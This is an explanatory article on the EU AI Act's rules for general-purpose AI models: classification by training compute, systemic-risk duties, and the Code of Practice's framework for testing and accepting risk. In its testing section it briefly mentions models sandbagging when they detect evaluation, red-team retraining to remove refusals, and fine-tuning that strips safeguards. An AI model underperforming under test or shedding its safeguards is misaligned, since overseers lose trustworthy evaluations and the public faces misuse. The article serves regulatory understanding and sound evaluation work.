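# Binding duties on the developers of the largest AI models under the EU AI Act

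## The AI Act, its rules for AI models, and the argument for binding duties

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, applies in stages, and covers any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most of the Act regulates particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. A shorter part, Chapter V, regulates the large models that such products run on and places the heaviest duties on the few companies that develop the most capable ones. Since 2023 governments, companies and researchers have argued over whether those companies should have legal duties at all, and a newer debate is about whether their current duties are strong enough.

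### Rules for uses and rules for models

Under EU product-safety law, the maker of a lift or a toy checks the product against legal requirements before selling it, attaches a CE mark to declare that it conforms, and answers to inspectors afterwards. The AI Act borrows this method. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in its FAQ that the company behind an AI product in a sensitive area must run a conformity assessment, draw up a declaration, attach the CE mark and enter the product in an EU database.

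How much a company must do depends on what its product is for. The European Commission's overview of the law distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine practices that the Act bans outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks CVs, marks exams or scores borrowers. Their makers will have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, which a 2026 amendment postponed until December 2027. Chatbots and deepfakes fall under lighter transparency rules, which mostly require companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or looking at machine-made content. Everything else, from spam filters to video games, is free of obligations. When the Act was proposed, officials expected this last group to make up about 85% of all AI systems.

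This scheme is hard to apply to a large language model, which is not built for one particular use. The same model can answer a bank's customers and help someone write malware, so no single risk level fits it. Chapter V therefore attaches its duties to the model itself, "regardless of what is or will be its ultimate use", in the words of the European Commission's March 2025 question-and-answer page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

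The chapter has two tiers of duties, and Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the text as amended in 2026. Every company that supplies a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, pass information to the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The second tier covers only models "with systemic risk", mainly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation has such capabilities. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

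### Who is who

Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software firm builds a customer-service tool from the model by adding a chat window, instructions and a link to account records. A bank buys the tool and puts it on its website. The Act gives each of the three a different name and different duties, and much of the dispute over the law is about which duties each should have.

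The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the Act's definitions, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. In the 2023 debate, people mostly called this a "foundation model". An AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The bank's tool is a system. The trained model inside it is a component, and becomes a system only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface.

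The model provider, or developer, is the company that develops a model or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A bank that paid a contractor to train a model and then released it there under the bank's own brand would therefore be the model provider. It would not be the provider if it only bought licences for its staff to use an existing model. The European Commission gives almost the same example, of an employer handing out licences, and adds that the employer need not check whether the model complies with the Act.

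The software firm is a downstream provider because it builds an AI system on a model. The model is usually somebody else's, but the definition also covers a company that builds on its own. A developer that trains a model and then offers the public a chatbot built on it therefore has the duties of both a model provider and a downstream provider. A software firm that retrains somebody else's model heavily enough also becomes the provider of the modified version.

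The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. Its customers are not deployers when they ask it about their own accounts, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

If the bank now buys a second tool, built on the same model, to decide who gets a loan, that tool counts as high-risk because credit scoring is on the high-risk list. Once the high-risk rules apply, the software firm will have to carry out a conformity assessment, and the bank will have to assign trained staff to oversee the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, gives a bank that scores credit this way as a standard example of a deployer. The model provider's duties under Chapter V, which bind no one else in the chain, do not change and would be the same if no bank ever used the model.

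### From the 2021 proposal to enforcement

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The next month the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, announced its position in *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022). It extended some high-risk requirements to "general purpose AI systems", but only after a later act specified how. The European Parliament went further in 2023 and wrote duties for foundation models directly into its version. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct. On 9 December 2023, after three days of talks that the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* describes as a marathon, negotiators agreed on a law that included model rules. The Code of Practice and the Guidelines followed in July 2025. The Code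 is a voluntary document in which independent experts set out how model providers can meet their duties, and the Guidelines are the Commission's non-binding reading of which models and companies the rules cover. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

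Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet the duties and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

### Who supervises whom

A single body, the AI Office, supervises model providers. The Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence, and under Article 3, any reference to it in the Act means the Commission. It can demand documents from a provider, run its own evaluations of a model, order the provider to reduce a risk, and have the model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission also decides which models pose systemic risk among those that fall outside the computation test, and it can change that test as the technology develops.

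A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. The panel's one formal power is to issue a "qualified alert", which can prompt the Commission to put a particular model under the heavier duties.

National authorities supervise AI systems, with some exceptions. Where one company provides both the model and the system, the AI Office supervises both, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office also supervises systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. In the running example, a national authority checks that the customer-service tool tells people they are talking to a machine, while the AI Office supervises the model company and any chatbot that company sells under its own name. Two other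 bodies, the AI Board, in which the member states coordinate, and an advisory forum for companies and other interested groups, have no enforcement powers.

### The argument in five premises

The case for putting legal duties on the developers of the largest models rests on five claims.

1. The most capable models can materially help people cause large-scale harm.
2. Developers can prevent part of that harm that deployers cannot.
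3. Developers will not do so reliably unless the law obliges them.
4. Lawmakers can confine the duty to a few developers at acceptable cost.
5. The duty as written covers the danger, and the authorities can enforce it.

The first premise depends on the word "materially", because a model that only repeats information available in any library gives little help. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with a model's help than without it. The harms in question are mainly misuse to make pathogens, mount cyberattacks and spread disinformation, and uplift may differ among the three. Officials take the premise as given. As enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in a statement reported by Verdict that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale".

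The claim about prevention depends on what developers and deployers each control. The model company in the example chooses the training data, can test the model for dangerous abilities before release, and can train it to refuse certain requests. The bank can do none of this, but it decides who uses the tool, for what, and whether a person checks the answers. Teichmann argues from this split that each party's duties should match what it controls, so developers should be responsible for the model's design and deployers for the setting in which it is used. The claim is only that developers can prevent "part" of the harm, so it holds if they can stop some misuse but not all of it. It fails if deployers could have stopped the same misuse just as well.

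The next claim, about incentives, is that a developer free to drop a precaution will sometimes drop it, for instance when a competitor is about to release first. One can accept this without believing that developers are careless, and it is compatible with a good deal of voluntary testing. The three governments that preferred codes of conduct in 2023 were in effect assuming that developers would keep their precautions without being legally required to.

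The European Commission said in 2025 that "a handful of companies" were developing models with systemic risk, and that training a model above the presumption's threshold cost tens of millions of euros. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, counts between 5 and 15 such companies worldwide. A low count makes the fourth premise easier to defend but doesn't settle it, because a rule that binds ten companies may still slow down the thousands that build on their models, or discourage a developer from publishing a model for anyone to download.

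The last premise combines a claim about the text with one about the authorities. A duty might leave out a danger, or name it so loosely that a developer and a regulator read it differently. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new legal commentary on Chapter V, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". Even a clear duty does little if the AI Office lacks the staff or the will to use its powers.

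### Two disputes

People who argue about the AI Act and the largest developers are often arguing about different questions. One is whether the law should bind these developers at all. That depends on the claims about harm, prevention, incentives and cost, and a critic needs to refute only one of them. For example, a duty would add nothing if models gave attackers no real help, or if developers would take the same precautions without it. The other question is whether the present duties bind developers enough, which depends only on the fifth premise.

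Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports on a letter in which researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She takes it as settled that developers should have duties, but worries that they won't be enforced.

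Some objections count against the AI Act as it stands but not against binding duties in general. If a critic shows that Chapter V is vague, or that the AI Office is too small for its task, a supporter of binding duties may well answer by asking for clearer text and more inspectors. The dispute over the Act and the dispute over binding duties overlap on cost. Almost every proposal to extend the duties or enforce them more strictly also makes them more expensive to obey, which makes it harder to defend the claim that Europe can have them at an acceptable cost.

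## Which models are covered

The case for binding duties depends on a rule that covers the dangerous models but only a small number of developers. Under Chapter V, a model must count as general-purpose before it can count as a model with systemic risk. The main evidence for both classifications is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

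### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model by its generality and the range of tasks it can perform, regardless of how it learns. Most such models learn by self-supervision, which means predicting missing pieces of raw data instead of copying answers that people have labelled, but the European Commission's reproduction of the definition mentions this only as one case. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market.

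The definition sets no numerical threshold, so the developer of a medium-sized language model could not tell from it whether the law applied. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply an "indicative criterion". A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

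The figure is based on a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. It says that a model with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and a large amount of training data should count as general. The Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size and found that training them had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The figure corresponds only loosely to parameter count. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters fell below it, while one with only 600 million exceeded it because its developer had trained it on eleven times as much text. The Commission chose language as the other half of the test because, in its view, no other kind of output allows models to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason" to the same degree.

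The test is not conclusive in either direction. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech passes because it generates text, yet the European Commission would not treat it as general-purpose, because it only does transcription well. A model below the compute threshold can, in exceptional cases, count if it handles a wide range of tasks, as the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms.

To be covered, a model also has to reach the EU market. Offering it there through a programming interface, a download, a chatbot or a phone app is enough. Internal use also counts if the internal process is essential to a product that the company sells, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer outside Europe can avoid the rules by excluding the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, the European Commission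 regards that company as the model's provider.

### What "systemic risk" means

Article 3(64) of the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects this level to rise as models improve, so a model could meet the definition in the year of its release and fall short of it two years later without having changed.

Under Article 3(65), a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to these capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or can reasonably be expected to harm, public health or security, people's safety or fundamental rights, or society in general. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products that companies build on it. A model's ability to write working malware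 might meet this last condition, since every product built on the model could inherit the ability, but a faulty link to one bank's account records would not.

Article 51 places models in the upper tier based on their capabilities, so how the two definitions fit together is open to dispute. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also exhibit systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The Commission's view is that a model enters the upper tier as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and that a provider that thinks its model harmless must come forward and prove it. On the paper's reading, a developer could presumably demand a finding of risk before it accepted the heavier duties.

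### Three routes into the upper tier

A general-purpose model can qualify as a systemic-risk model through an assessment of its capabilities, its training compute, or a decision by the Commission.

The assessment is the basic rule. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, it should rest on "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission is responsible for specifying these in delegated acts, measures that fill in or update the technical parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. It had not yet done so when it published the Guidelines in July 2025, so developers had no official test to run.

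The compute route fills that gap with the presumption, which applies above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure for a general-purpose model.

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model that falls below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* points out that only one of these criteria concerns compute. Another is the type of input and output that a model handles. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

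The first two routes do not match. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model "meets the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", which is high-impact capability, however shown. In the Guidelines, however, the Commission says that until it adopts a delegated act, only two events trigger this duty: crossing the compute threshold and heavily modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A developer whose model matched the best in the world with less compute than the threshold would therefore owe the heavier duties from the first day but, on the Commission's reading, would not have to notify it.

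### Working out the compute

For a standard large language model, the Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. The six comes from the way training works. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and then about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

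The formula assumes a dense model, in which every token passes through every parameter. Many large models instead use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these, P is best taken as the number of active parameters, those that a single token uses. Two older models, from 2024, show how much the design can matter.

| Model | Parameters in use per token | Training tokens | Approximate compute | Against 10^25 |
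|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, largest version (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | above |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | below |
| Hypothetical model | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | at the line |

The Act counts operations performed, so the lower figure is the right one for DeepSeek-V3, and the model falls short of the threshold by a factor of three. Putting its total of 671 billion parameters into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place it well above the threshold. The hypothetical model shows that an efficient design gives no permanent exemption, since a developer that keeps adding training data will eventually cross the threshold.

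A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes chips that peak at 989 trillion operations a second and run at half that speed. At that speed, 10,000 chips would need a little over three weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP.

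The Commission's general rule is that developers must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected set of data) and for producing artificial training data. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, and producing artificial data that is publicly accessible. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a company that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith might have used nearly 1.2 × 10^25.

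### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips for a large training run long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run starts. A developer planning a model the size of Llama 3.1 would have to notify before training had properly begun. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the total for as long as it develops the model. A company that fails to notify when required risks a fine, and the Commission can still designate the model.

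In the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" does not belong in the upper tier, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or, for a model still in training, forecasts of them. The most promising argument is that the model does not match the most advanced models at the time of notification. The Commission will then consider how far the model exceeds the threshold and anything else that bears on its abilities. A provider cannot escape classification by promising safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because the Commission considers that the risk remains and that such safeguards are part of what the heavier duties exist to secure.

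The duties continue while the Commission considers the case, so a provider cannot delay them by filing a weak objection. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

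Most European firms that work with these models adapt ones built by others. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that firms making only a small modification "should not be unduly burdened" with all the obligations. Under the Guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The working test is again based on compute, and the modification must use more than a third of the compute used for the original training.

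If the software firm from the earlier example adapted the largest Llama 3.1 model, it would become the provider only after using about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the amount that puts a new model in the upper tier. It would need to train on over five trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens of customer-service records would use less than 0.01% of the original compute. If the firm neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

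A firm whose modification reaches the threshold must document only its own changes and its own data. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified one is too, and the firm takes on the heavier duties. The European Commission says that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

Compute is a less useful measure for modified models than for new ones. A short fine-tuning run that stops a model from refusing dangerous requests could change its risk a great deal while using far less than a third of the original compute. The principle would cover the firm that did this, but the working test would not. The one-third threshold also leaves an odd gap just below the upper tier. Suppose one developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total exceeds 10^25, but the second company has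 used only 31% as much compute as the original developer, so on the working test alone it is not the provider of the model it has moved into the upper tier.

### Strong models that are cheap to train

The threshold relies on a link between compute and capability, and developers can weaken that link in several ways. One is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Suppose a developer has spent 10^26 FLOP training a large model with 200 billion active parameters, then uses it to generate a trillion tokens of private training text, which takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, made up of that text and other data, takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The small model's total is less than a quarter of the threshold, because the Commission lets the developer leave out the compute that trained the large model.

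The Commission might still argue that a small model distilled from a developer's own large one shares the large model's status. It treats everything a provider does after the main training run as part of the same model's life, and it gives distillation as one reason for this broad view. But this argument is hard to reconcile with the permission to ignore the large model's compute, and it would not cover models distilled by a different company.

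Developers can also train a finished model further to work through problems step by step. This training counts towards the total, but a developer starting from a model like DeepSeek-V3 could use twice the original training compute on it before crossing 10^25. The compute that a model uses afterwards to answer questions never counts. Letting a model "think" for longer can make its answers much better, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the Act's threshold does not address this. The paper cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list heavy use of compute at this stage as one of four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below the threshold. Another is to reuse parts of existing models, which the Guidelines limit by requiring a developer that builds on existing parameters to add the compute that trained them.

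The law can still cover any of these models that matches the most advanced ones in capability, because the capability assessment has no minimum compute. But the Commission would first have to find the model, through its own monitoring or an alert from the Scientific Panel, and by then people might already have downloaded it.

### A protein-design model outside the rules

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that ESM3 could make some steps towards a biological weapon easier, but conclude that the heavier duties do not apply to it.

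The obstacle is the first of the two steps, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, however dangerous a specialised one may be. The Commission's test requires a model to generate language, evidently meaning human language, whereas ESM3 generates sequences of amino acids. The Commission's examples of models outside the scope include one trained for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems", which comes close to describing ESM3. Yet the Act's drafters plainly had biology in mind. A recital on systemic risk mentions lower barriers to weapons development, and Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant type of input or output. That example has little effect if no model working mainly with such sequences can reach the second step, where the annex applies.

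The training compute that Qureshi and colleagues give for the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download, needs correcting. They put it at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Their own inputs give 6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 771 billion tokens, or about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly one-fifteenth of the threshold. Training on the same data several times would raise the total, but reaching the threshold would take more than fifteen passes. The published figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better and probably belongs to it.

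The correction affects how to judge the paper's remedies. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission drop or broaden the language requirement in the Guidelines, which it can do alone. That would help with the largest version, which users can reach only through a filtered service. The small version, which nobody can withdraw, would still fail the compute half of the test, so the Commission would have to treat it as an exception. It could, because the model's 1.4 billion parameters exceed the figure in the recital. Qureshi and colleagues prefer that the Commission read "generality" broadly, designate ESM3 and then revise the Guidelines to match. Amending the Act so that Annex XIII applied to any model would be more robust but slow. Export controls could limit the spread of such models abroad but would not address misuse inside the EU.

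A broad reading, under which a wide range of tasks within protein science is enough for generality, might also cover a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and sea ice. Its makers would then have to produce documents and copyright policies with no gain in safety. Amending the Act would avoid this by tying the heavier duties to dangerous capability without stretching the word "general". ESM3 is therefore a good objection to the text of Chapter V, but not to binding duties as such.

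### Is compute the right measure?

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer knows its compute budget before it trains a model, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Compute is also a single number that developers can estimate from ordinary records. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports the threshold "for now" because developers must track compute anyway to work out their energy use. It argues that data volume would be a worse guide because quality matters more than quantity, and that benchmarks go out of date quickly and lack common standards. It asks for a test based on capabilities as an alternative. A compute threshold also helps small firms, because a company that cannot afford tens of millions of euros for a training run does not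 have to hire anyone to prove that its model is harmless.

However, compute measures the resources used to train a model and is a poor guide to the harm the model can do to people. According to the recital behind the threshold, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capabilities and systemic risk. The Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy", though the most suitable one at present. The figures also come from the developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that every jurisdiction it compares relies on self-reporting. In Europe, self-reporting gives a company just above the threshold a reason to underestimate its compute.

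The compute threshold is easier to defend as a first filter than as a definition of danger, and the Act mostly uses it as a filter. A provider can rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below it. But both corrections require someone to measure the model's capabilities, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

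A more serious problem is that a fixed compute threshold can become both too high and too low over time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours compute thresholds, concedes that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability and would soon make any fixed number outdated. That is a reason to lower the threshold. But training budgets are also growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. Researchers cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommend regular reviews and a threshold of 10^26, the figure in an American executive order that has since been revoked.

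Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, as Article 3(64) implies, it should rise as those models improve. But a threshold for identifying models that can help someone build a weapon should not depend on how advanced the newest models are, because an older model does not become safer when a better one appears. The definition follows the first aim, while the argument for binding duties depends on the second. A higher threshold would make the rules cheaper and easier to confine to a few companies, but it would also exempt some models that remain as dangerous as they were.

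Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but sets no formula or timetable. The Commission's research service has published six expert reports on how to classify models, including one on compute thresholds (JRC, 2025). The consolidated law of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, so the Commission had not used its power to amend it by then, and the 2026 amendment of the Act did not change it either.

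There seems to be no reliable public count of the models above the threshold, although the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to trade secrets. The closest figure is the earlier estimate of 5 to 15 companies worldwide, each of which may have several models. If training gets cheaper and the threshold stays at 10^25, more companies will cross it, including some whose models are well behind the best. Those companies can then try to argue, case by case, that they should not be covered.

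## What developers of the largest models must do

A developer whose model falls in the upper tier has the same duties as every other model provider, plus four more. The Act states these four briefly, so most of the practical detail comes from the Code of Practice.

### Duties of every model provider

Article 53 gives every model provider four duties. The provider must write technical documentation that explains how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, based on a template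 from the AI Office.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the law as it stood in July 2026, includes an exception for open models. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters does not have to write either set of documents, but it still needs the copyright policy and the summary. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

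Only providers of models in the upper tier must look for dangerous abilities in their models and address them. These duties come from Article 55 and have no equivalent in Article 53.

### The four extra duties

The provider must first evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as quoted in RGPD's *Article 55*. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, for example by disguising a request for malware as a school exercise.

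The second duty, the broadest of the four, is to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. The Act sets no level to which the provider must reduce these risks.

Third, the provider must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies. Where appropriate, it must also tell national authorities.

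The last duty is to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Someone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the provider's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests, so theft could undo much of the work done under the second duty.

### A written framework

The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns these four duties into ten commitments. It concerns only models with systemic risk. For example, suppose that the model company from the earlier example has signed the Code and is planning a new language model, Heron, which it expects to train with 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

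The company must write a framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risk. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about Heron and at least two weeks before releasing the model. If it notifies the Commission on 1 March, the framework must be ready by 29 March, and the AI Office must have access to an unredacted copy within five business days after that.

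In the framework, the company must explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it would need as the risk grows, and who in the company is responsible. It must also state whether outsiders, such as governments, can influence the decision to go ahead, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

The company also chooses when to run quick tests during development. It might test Heron each time the training compute doubles, or once a month, and the Code allows either if the company justifies its choice. The company must review the framework at least every 12 months after release, and earlier if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. A serious incident involving another developer's similar model could be such a reason.

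The American law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the final Code has less detail on these frameworks than earlier drafts and relies more on general principles. The firm thinks this leaves "a lack of clarity" for now about what a framework should contain.

### Which risks the company must assess

Four risks are compulsory for every model with systemic risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including cases where a model makes such weapons much easier to obtain or much more harmful
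- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also search for other risks under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It lists what it finds and then decides which risks are systemic in the Act's sense. Suppose it expects many people to use Heron as a companion and therefore lists a risk to public mental health, which is one of the Code's examples. If it then concludes that older and weaker models pose the same risk, it can treat the risk as not specific to high-impact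 capabilities and drop it. The AI Office might disagree, but the company decides first, and critics of the Code dispute how much it should be free to leave out.

For each risk that remains, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One for Heron might describe a person with some training in biology who asks the model why an attempt to grow a pathogen has failed. The Code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate".

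### Testing the model and estimating the risk

The company then analyses each risk. It gathers information that does not depend on Heron, such as research papers and records of past incidents. It tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be.

The tests must be at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond best practice. They define best practice as whatever the providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best methods. The standard can therefore rise as the industry improves, but it also depends partly on what the supervised companies agree among themselves.

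The rules on how thoroughly to test are stricter. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. This could mean giving Heron extra tools and computing time, or retraining it to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Testers should also have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing only the public version would mostly measure how often Heron refuses, and would show little about what an attacker could do after getting past the refusals. Testers must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse than it can because it detects that it is being tested.

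Testers also need enough time, and the Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the subject. The Code suggests a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field.

The company can express the resulting estimate in numbers, such as a probability range and a range of damage in euros, or in words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". An estimate in words is easier to defend where nobody has good data, as with a biological attack that has never happened. But it is hard to check, because two companies may mean very different things by "unlikely".

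### Deciding what risk is acceptable

Under the Code, the company may then continue to develop, release or use Heron only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, both individually and overall. Neither the Code nor the Act gives a figure for acceptable risk, and the company sets the criteria itself.

For the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers and why they keep the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, models can improve after the assessment, and attackers can defeat safeguards.

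Suppose the company asks people without laboratory training to plan and correct a series of harmless biology experiments, some with Heron's help and some with only a search engine. It places a model in Tier 1 if the model raises their success rate by less than 10 percentage points, in Tier 2 if the increase is between 10 and 30 points, and in Tier 3 if it is larger. The company decides that it can release a Tier 2 model with strong filters but will not release a Tier 3 model. Heron raises the success rate by 24 points. The company adds a margin of 5 points in case the test underestimated the model. The total of 29 points keeps Heron in Tier 2, so the company releases it with strong filters.

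A competitor that set the boundary of Tier 3 at 25 points would have to hold back the same model, given the same test result and margin. Both companies could be following the Code, provided that each could justify its boundary.

The company can also move the boundary later, since the Code does not forbid it. If Heron's successor raises the success rate by 35 points, the company may revise the framework so that Tier 3 becomes acceptable with better safeguards, and add a Tier 4 above it. It must justify the new criteria, record how and why it changed them, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

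There are good reasons to leave this to the company. Researchers have no agreed scale for these risks, and a number written into the Code in 2025 might have relied on tests that were useless a year later. The company also knows its own model best. But it earns money from a release and would bear only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe, so its view of acceptable risk may differ from the public's.

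The AI Office can partly correct for this. The company has to submit its reasons, and following the Code does not prove that it has met its legal duty to mitigate systemic risk. The Office could therefore argue that the company set its limit too high, but the law contains no limit that the Office could cite. In decisions about whether to accept a risk, the Code binds a company much more firmly to a procedure and its own written criteria than to any particular level of safety.

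If the company finds a risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, it must act before going further, which may mean postponing the release, restricting access, or withdrawing a model already on the market. It must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment from the beginning.

### When outsiders must test the model

With two exceptions, the Code also requires outside evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. They must be independent of the company in finances, operations and management, and have expertise in the risk, experience with testing models and sound information security. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without their express permission.

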